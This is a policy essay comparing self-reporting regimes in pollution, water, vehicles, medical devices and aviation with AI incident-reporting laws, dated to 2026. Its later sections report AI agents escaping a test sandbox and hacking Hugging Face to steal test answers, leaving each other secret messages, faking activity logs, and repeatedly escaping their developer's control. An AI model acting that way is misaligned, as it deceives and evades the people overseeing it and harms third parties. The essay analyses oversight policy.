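A 1996 court ruling required many heavily polluting factories in Gujarat to send the state's pollution regulator an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. On paper, the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and could close a factory or have its electricity cut off.

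The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Auditors and factories said that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), although a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. An auditor paid only 10,000 rupees couldn't have taken all the required readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose about half of the factories and randomly assigned each an auditor. They paid these auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, unannounced and typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least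 accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the colleges to a sample of these factories too, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7 percent of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 percent above it. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported about 16 percent of readings above the limit, and the colleges found 44 percent.

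Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, so many auditors were probably writing down a passing number instead of measuring.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit. The improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest firms, because audit firms that worked in both groups reported more violations at the factories assigned to them than at those that had hired them. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still reported 39 percent of particle readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14 percent there.

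Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system were polluting 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, though the difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The dirtiest factories probably responded most because they had the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

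The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but there was no control group to isolate its effect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have done much without the repeat measurements, since an auditor could have kept the money or passed some of it back to the factory.

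Each year, about 30 percent of factories in the new system filed no audit, much the same as in the old system. Some weren't obliged to file, but the results suggest that under the old rules the dirtiest factories were especially likely not to. The study also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. Still, it is the strongest available evidence that independent verification, meaning a check by someone whom the reporting body neither chooses nor pays, makes reports more truthful. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution.

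### Chemical releases

Each year, US factories report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), without any auditor, how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, and the EPA publishes the figures. Congress created this program, the Toxics Release Inventory, in 1986, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law lets factories estimate the amounts instead of measuring them.

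Reported releases to the air fell sharply over the years. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton 2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors, which did not always show a similar drop. This is weaker evidence of false reporting than the Gujarat results, because an air monitor may stand miles from the factory and pick up the same chemical from traffic or other plants. In Gujarat, the colleges sampled the same chimneys and drains as the auditors.

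Marchi and Hamilton also used Benford's law, which describes the first digits in many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large. Under the law, a number starts with the digit d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30 percent start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. Made-up numbers tend not to follow this pattern. Where the monitor readings followed it, the factories' reports should have too, and a mismatch would be a warning sign.

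The inventory's release and disposal figures as a whole do follow Benford's law, which is some evidence against widespread fabrication. But a factory that cut every true figure by 30 percent would leave the pattern intact, so the law is better at catching careless fabrication than steady understatement. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied the same method to lead and concluded that reporting had become more accurate, a result it called a puzzle.

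Publishing the inventory pressures these factories to look clean. A company can do that by reducing its releases or by changing how it estimates them, and readers can't tell which it did.

### Drinking water

Publication seems to have worked better for drinking water. In 1996 Congress required water suppliers to give their customers a yearly report that includes any violations of safety standards. Suppliers with 10,000 or more customers had to mail it, and the largest also had to post it online. Smaller suppliers could publish it in a newspaper, and the smallest only had to provide it on request.

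Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 Massachusetts water suppliers between 1990 and 2003. They estimated that having to mail the reports cut the larger suppliers' total violations by 30 to 44 percent. A national follow-up by Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, found about 33 percent fewer violations of health standards, an improvement that lasted at least four years. Nationally, the method of delivery mattered little. Because the law covered every supplier at once, the national estimate relies heavily on comparing the years before and after it, so other changes in the late 1990s could have contributed.

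More surprisingly, Baker and colleagues think the reports most likely worked because suppliers learned something from collecting and reporting their own results. Most water suppliers are local monopolies, so customers could hardly switch. If angry voters had forced the improvement, its size should have varied with the income or politics of the area, and it didn't. Baker and colleagues had no data on what happened inside the suppliers, so their explanation is a guess reached by ruling out others. It fits the view that a report can be useful even if its addressee never reads it, as does the NRC's late discovery of an overexposed worker.

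But the violations in these studies come from the suppliers' own tests. Bennear and colleagues (2009) found in *Sampling Out* that some Massachusetts suppliers avoided recording violations by taking extra samples. The bacteria rule then in force allowed larger suppliers up to 5 percent positive samples a month. A supplier with 3 positives in 40 samples, or 7.5 percent, was in violation. If it took 20 more samples and all were clean, it had 3 in 60, or exactly 5 percent, and no violation to report, even though the water was the same.

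Some of the drop in violations could therefore be a drop in recorded violations rather than actual ones. The researchers couldn't check this nationally, because that would have meant reading paper files for more than 46,000 suppliers. They did look for another kind of evasion, and found no sign that suppliers were adding more disinfectant to kill bacteria, which creates more of the by-products that may cause cancer.

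States introduce more errors when they report violations to the EPA. According to a GAO audit that Baker and colleagues cite, states correctly reported 76 percent of health violations but only about 16 percent of failures to monitor or report. A supplier that doesn't test its water will find no contamination, and the federal record usually won't show that it didn't test.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

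Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving vehicle automation. The requirement covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road, and automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving, as in a robotaxi. The agency's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, explains that a crash can count if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

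Until June 2025, companies had one day to report some crashes and five days to report others. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives them five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an air bag. Less serious crashes of automated driving systems go in a monthly report, and NHTSA generally no longer requires reports of damage of $1,000 or less.

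NHTSA stopped requiring a monthly report from companies with nothing new to report. This saves paperwork, but a missing report can now mean either that a company had nothing to report or that it failed to report. An agency's silence is ambiguous in the same way when the State Department asks it for non-binding agreements.

A company that reports late or falsely faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The duty to report begins when the company receives notice of a crash from any source, even an unverified press report. A company with good remote data from its cars will therefore learn of and report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, as NHTSA warns. NHTSA also doesn't collect the number of vehicles or the miles they travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

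Tesla's crash reports show that self-reporting can go badly wrong even with strict deadlines. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes, according to the Reuters article *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* (Shepardson, 2025). NHTSA's follow-up letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), lists more than 100 of them. In the letter, the agency also cited a newspaper article about a crash that killed four people and asked why Tesla had not reported it. Tesla had apparently discovered that some of its data sources weren't picking up crashes as intended and was working through old records. That sounds more like a fault than concealment, though the agency was still seeking answers.

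In March 2026, NHTSA raised a similar concern in a separate investigation into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system copes with glare, dust and other poor visibility. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency said that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led the company to under-report such crashes. Tesla had reported one fatal crash seven months after it happened. The day after filing that report, it began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras can't see properly.

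Even so, four of the reports prompted NHTSA to open the visibility investigation, whose first phase covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. Late and incomplete reports can reveal a possible defect, although they can't show how common it is.

The robotaxi company Cruise filed a false report about an October 2023 crash in San Francisco. One of its cars struck a pedestrian, stopped, then moved again and dragged the person 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report, a video conference and a second report, and gave a truthful account only after 15 days, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined Another $500K for Filing False Crash Report*. It later agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, and a further $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent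 Order*. When Cruise reviewed its older reports, it found four more that needed added details about what the automated system had done.

The Cruise crash was hard to cover up because it happened on a city street, involved an injured person, and was recorded on video by the car. A company whose product did harm without witnesses would find it much easier to leave something out.

Automakers also certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government checks later. NHTSA announced an audit of Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, its driverless taxi, after Tesla had begun running the cars commercially in Austin.

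Two senators have tried to use the crash data to judge whether automated cars are safe. In June 2026, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA after Reuters questioned Tesla's safety claims in an investigation. In the letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they complained that Tesla had compared its own crashes in which air bags went off with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which includes many milder ones. Companies don't have to report mileage or near misses to the agency, so the senators couldn't correct the comparison from official data. They also objected that Tesla regularly withholds crash descriptions as confidential business information, and said it was the only company to do so.

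The data helped the senators identify what was missing, but they learned about the misleading comparison from journalists who had interviewed former Tesla workers. NHTSA has described the order as an early warning of defects, and it was not designed to compare companies' safety.

The order was issued in April 2025 and expires after three years. NHTSA has announced a plan to propose a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. Unless it adopts one, the agency can loosen or drop the requirement without asking Congress.

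### Medical devices

A US manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days, when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that could contribute to such harm if it happened again. As with cars, the duty depends on what the company knows, and a company may not hear about a faulty pump unless the hospital complains.

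GAO estimated in 1986 that fewer than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. The estimate therefore does not describe today's system, but it shows how little a regulator may hear when the people who see a problem have no duty to report it.

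Late reports are easier to study than missing ones. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) covers 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed 71 percent of them within 30 days and 9 percent after more than 180 days, and most of the rest had missing or impossible dates. The manufacturers supply the date they learned of the problem, so the true share of late reports could be higher.

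Regulators sometimes receive reports that the public cannot see. In 2019 Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that the FDA had let some manufacturers file summaries in a database closed to the public. For 2016, the public database held 84 reports about surgical staplers, and the closed one held nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public record before choosing a stapler would have been badly misled, even though the manufacturers had followed the rules. The FDA ended the programme that year.

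### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation offers the strongest case for trusting people to report on themselves. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

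The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year, NASA took over handling the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, and NASA removes names before sharing the reports. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

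NASA's reporting system for pilots is almost the reverse of the Gujarat reform. Nobody checks most of the reports, and false ones usually go unpunished. But NASA can't punish pilots and has no airline to defend. Pilots also have little reason to lie, because their reports can't be used against them and may protect their licences.

The evidence that voluntary error reporting works is less direct than the evidence from Gujarat. Many people report their own errors, but nobody knows how many errors go unreported. Pilots have the most to gain from filing a report when they think a controller noticed their mistake, so mistakes that nobody else saw are probably under-represented.

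The system also depends on what reporters can notice. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, several US pilots used the system to complain about the aircraft, and one called the flight manual inadequate. Boeing had left the flight-control software involved in the crash out of the manual, so pilots who candidly reported their worries couldn't explain a fault in software they had never heard of. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March.

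### Conditions for truthful reports

These cases suggest six conditions that make self-reports more truthful or more useful. No regime meets all six, and only the Gujarat study tested any of them in an experiment.

| Condition | Evidence | Would a rare or new harm meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reporting body neither chooses nor pays the checker | False reports of compliance in Gujarat fell by about 80 percent | Yes, if the law requires it |
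| Someone else can measure the same thing | Colleges re-sampled factory pollution; Cruise's car recorded video | Often not |
| Everyone knows what counts as a reportable event | Pollution limits and air bags are clear, though suppliers could still game the bacteria rule | Often not |
| Hiding a problem costs more than reporting it | Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up | Only if someone is likely to discover it |
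| People who report honestly have protection | Pilots report their own errors | Yes, if the law provides it |
| Outsiders can read and compare reports | Drinking-water notices helped; missing mileage makes crash data hard to compare | Only in part, because there are few cases |

The second condition is probably the hardest to meet. A factory pollutes every day, so a college could check an auditor's reading ten days later. A strange failure in a new product may happen only once, inside a company's computers, and leave evidence that only the company holds. An independent auditor can repeat the company's tests, but this won't reveal an accident the company never disclosed.

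Large penalties don't fully make up for a low chance of discovery. NHTSA's maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million. If the chance of discovery is one in two, a company that hides a crash faces an expected penalty of up to about $70 million. If it is one in a hundred, the expected penalty is at most about $1.4 million, which may be much less than the cost of a recall or a lost market. Criminal charges and damage to the company's reputation add to the risk, but they also depend on discovery.

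Even honest reports provide little evidence about rare harms. Suppose a company runs 100 independent trials of a new system and truthfully reports no accidents. The accident rate could still be as high as 3 percent, because a system with that rate would get through 100 trials without an accident about 5 percent of the time. Legislators would need to know the number of trials to see this, and NHTSA doesn't collect that kind of figure for cars.

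Near misses could help, because there are more of them than accidents. But companies don't have to report most near misses, and their engineers are often the only people who see them. Aviation dealt with this by protecting the individuals who noticed something and having them report to a body that couldn't punish them. This would be harder inside a single company, where a report with the name removed may still identify the person who wrote it if only a few people saw the event.

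## AI laws and bills that depend on developers' own reports

An AI company can easily be in this position, because it tests new models on its own computers. Governments have nevertheless relied mostly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report their own failures. The developer reports to an agency, which passes on to legislators whatever the law requires or allows. If the developer leaves out a hazard, even a candid agency cannot tell legislators about it.

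### Four reporting schemes

Two American state laws and the European Union's AI Act depend on developers' own reports, as did a presidential order until 2025. The table gives a model's size as the number of calculations used to train it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | October 2023 to January 2025 |
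| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ calculations | Same as California | Generally above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological data |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | No duty to report incidents |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office | Department of Commerce |
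| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $10,000 and a year in prison |
| Outside check | None required | None required | The Commission may test models | None required |
| What legislators must receive | Anonymous yearly summary | Yearly report, according to the governor's office | Reviews of how the Act is working | Nothing |

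California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident.

The company decides what to put in its framework. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that developers only had to explain "whether and how" they deal with these risks. Brookings lists independent assessments among the required contents, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, points out that the law doesn't make companies hire outside auditors. A company has to follow the framework it publishes. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter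 #63*, it also may not lie about its catastrophic risks or about whether it is following the framework.

Developers send two other documents privately to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires. One summarizes any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models, and is due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The other is a report on any "critical safety incident". It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the list reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack.

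The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the state is allowed, but not required, to share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government. Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send legislators a yearly summary that contains only anonymous and aggregated incident information. An incident in early January 2027 might therefore not appear in a summary until January 2028. The law's heaviest duties probably apply to fewer than a dozen companies, so Cal OES may have to remove a lot of detail to keep them anonymous. The sharing provision doesn't mention the quarterly summaries on internal use, so legislators may never see them, although they are the documents most likely to describe a model that the public hasn't seen.

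Legislators replaced much of the original text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The main differences are a shorter deadline and a new office that can write rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York also sets a higher penalty for repeat violations, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Both states require a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), so a developer could comply by disclosing that none did.

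The EU AI Act gives the regulator much more power. Article 55 requires developers of the largest models to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act defines an incident as serious only if it leads to harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. But the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow to show compliance, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to report them. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The largest EU fine for a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

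Members of the European Parliament see little of this information directly. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report to them on how the law is working, with the first full review due in 2029.

The only federal duty of this kind came from Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about military supply, to make developers report their largest training runs, security measures and safety test results to the Department of Commerce. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting this information every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the rule became final. Section 4.2 never required a report to Congress, but until it ended, legislators could have questioned the department about what developers reported.

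### The Hugging Face breach

The first serious test of these laws came in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems using "tens of thousands of automated actions" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its own agents were responsible.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

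SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report any of this, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

The threshold for a critical safety incident is high. Three of the four kinds require that somebody has already been harmed. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so New York's shorter deadline wouldn't have helped.

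Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet some of these conditions but probably not all. They also pointed out that the law is circular, because it requires a detailed account of an incident only if the model deceived its developer, and nobody can tell whether it did without such an account.

When they wrote, in July, outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, they reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Even with this much better evidence of deception, a lawyer could argue that the breach didn't demonstrate enough additional catastrophic risk. But Snow gave the state's view on 10 August, before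 the most relevant evidence was public, and OpenAI had no duty to file a report that might have supplied it.

The faked logs also create a problem that Gujarat's factories didn't have. An AI developer's record of an incident may come partly from the system that caused it, and that system might have altered the record. An honest company could then file a false report without knowing it.

METR and Redwood had access only because OpenAI chose to give it, and OpenAI limited what they could study. They looked at 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident, so a committee wouldn't learn from their report whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

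### Alleged violations and a lawsuit

Outsiders don't know how many incident reports developers have filed under SB 53, because the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing of the Assembly committee she chairs that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

The published frameworks are easier to check. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, first accused OpenAI of violating the law in February, over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the accusation and considered the wording of its safety policy ambiguous.

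The second accusation, in September, is more specific. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains that in May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, all without tiers. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal policy. According to the Midas Project, that policy doesn't cover loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face breach had just illustrated.

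OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It described the older policy as the foundation of its safety work and the newer framework as an explanation of how that work fits the regulations. That may be how OpenAI sees the two documents, but it doesn't explain why the promised tiers are missing.

The episode supports arguments both for and against SB 53. A small nonprofit was able to find an apparent violation by comparing two public documents, without a subpoena. But Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, noted that companies choose their own rules and only have to follow those. If OpenAI had promised less, it would have had fewer commitments to violate. The penalties are also small. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, while a carmaker could owe NHTSA more than that for filing a single crash report 108 days late.

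California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026), and sued it on 16 November, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

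In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and instead sent publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A court has yet to test these claims.

Before the lawsuit, OpenAI had volunteered some information, including six further cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (2026). Differing definitions may explain part of the gap between six and 80, since many of the 80 could have been brief escapes that harmed nobody. But readers of the company's announcements had no way to know that a much longer list existed until an official with subpoena power revealed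 it.

Cal OES's first yearly summary to the Legislature is due on 1 January 2027. If Cal OES applies the threshold as Snow described it, the summary will omit escapes that hurt nobody. The Legislature could then receive a summary listing no incidents for a year in which one company lost control of its agents more than 80 times. The NRC's lists of abnormal occurrences at nuclear sites also omit lesser events, but the NRC at least receives reports of those events from the companies it regulates.

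### How Congress found out

No federal law required anyone to tell Congress about these incidents. The table shows how each of the main events of 2026 became public.

| Event | How it became public |
|---|---|
| Hijacking of a German website by OpenAI's agents, May | Reuters, months later |
| Hugging Face breach, July | Hugging Face's blog, then OpenAI's announcement |
| Unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's models | The companies' announcements |
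| Dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers, October | OpenAI's announcement and the researchers' replies |
| More than 80 losses of control at OpenAI | California's lawsuit, November |
| Weaknesses in cryptography, December | A warning from the National Security Agency, then a joint statement by the companies |

None of these events became public through a report that an AI law required. Members of Congress may have heard more in private, but Mission Local reports that they demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". They did learn from an outside evaluator, METR. According to CyberScoop, it testified that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or simply instruct the models not to misbehave.

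By September, many people in Congress were alarmed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes the public's alarm to the hacking incidents, an Anthropic researcher who resigned with a warning that AI could "kill all humans", and a call for a slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The alarm in Congress almost certainly came from the same news, since there was no mandated report that could have caused it.

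A House bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities dates from 25 June, three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The summer's news therefore seems to have made some members' existing interest more urgent without yet producing a law.

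The breach fits McCubbins and Schwartz's idea of a fire alarm because a victim complained. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If that is true, even a strict duty to report would not have produced an earlier warning, because OpenAI didn't know. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs. A rule requiring developers to monitor their tests would have helped more than a shorter reporting deadline.

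### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators like METR depend on a company's staff to tell them where to look. A dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely staff can do so. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says that an investigation found the researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

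The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can have good reasons to control its secrets and still frighten staff into telling evaluators less than they should.

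SB 53 would give limited protection in a case like this. It bars developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a serious danger, but only if they report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with it. A report to METR would not qualify. SB 53 gives AI researchers who explain a problem to an independent expert nothing like the protection pilots have when they report their mistakes to NASA.

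### The cryptography disclosure

In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December 2026, the companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

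The public had a hint a few days earlier, on 2 December, when the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards. In the 4 December newsletter *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) linked this warning to disclosures from the two companies.

The companies sensibly told the officials best able to protect vulnerable systems and withheld the details an attacker would want. But this left the executive branch to decide which members of Congress to tell about the weaknesses, and when. It is unclear whether any committee knew before 2 December. The President must by law keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but a private company's discovery is not clearly one. A law that required developers to report to an agency, but did not require the agency to tell Congress, would not have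 changed this.

### The federal proposals and the six conditions

By early December Congress had three detailed bills, which Hashim and colleagues compare. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least prescriptive, and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor.

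According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

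These proposals would improve accuracy most, because all of them involve someone other than the developer. Under SAFE, the government would do the testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations, whose value will depend on who chooses and pays them. Anthropic's draft wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence, which could let developers pick lenient ones. The White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This may not be much of an improvement, because factories also hired their own auditors under Gujarat's old system.

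Evaluators who work inside a company would also improve the delivery of information, at least between developers and the government, because they might notice an incident that the company never reports or hasn't recognised.

Timing is SAFE's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra in about two months. Amodei's proposed wait would give officials time to read an evaluation before its findings went out of date. But the wait is short for a government, since the Pentagon has taken three to six months just to find and assign the reports that Congress orders.

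The other three conditions (access, reading and use) concern legislators themselves. Published comparisons of these proposals concentrate on what the regulator would receive and could do. That is understandable, since a regulator with the power to block a model doesn't need Congress to act each time. But Congress would still need to know whether the regulator was using that power well, and it would learn this mostly from the regulator's own reports. Those would have the usual problems of mandated reports, lateness and omission, and much of the detail would be secret.

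How good the information needs to be also depends on the legal standard for blocking a model. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and a developer's "short and plain statement" is unlikely to be enough. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could act on a judgement that the risk was unacceptable.

California may move before Congress does. Kuang reported that in September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations came out in November and, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and an emergency power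 to shut models down. The three bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some of them, although the company has promised to rewrite that part. Whether state laws stay in force matters for reporting because, until Congress passes something, they are the main source of mandatory incident reports in the United States.

### Objections to stricter reporting

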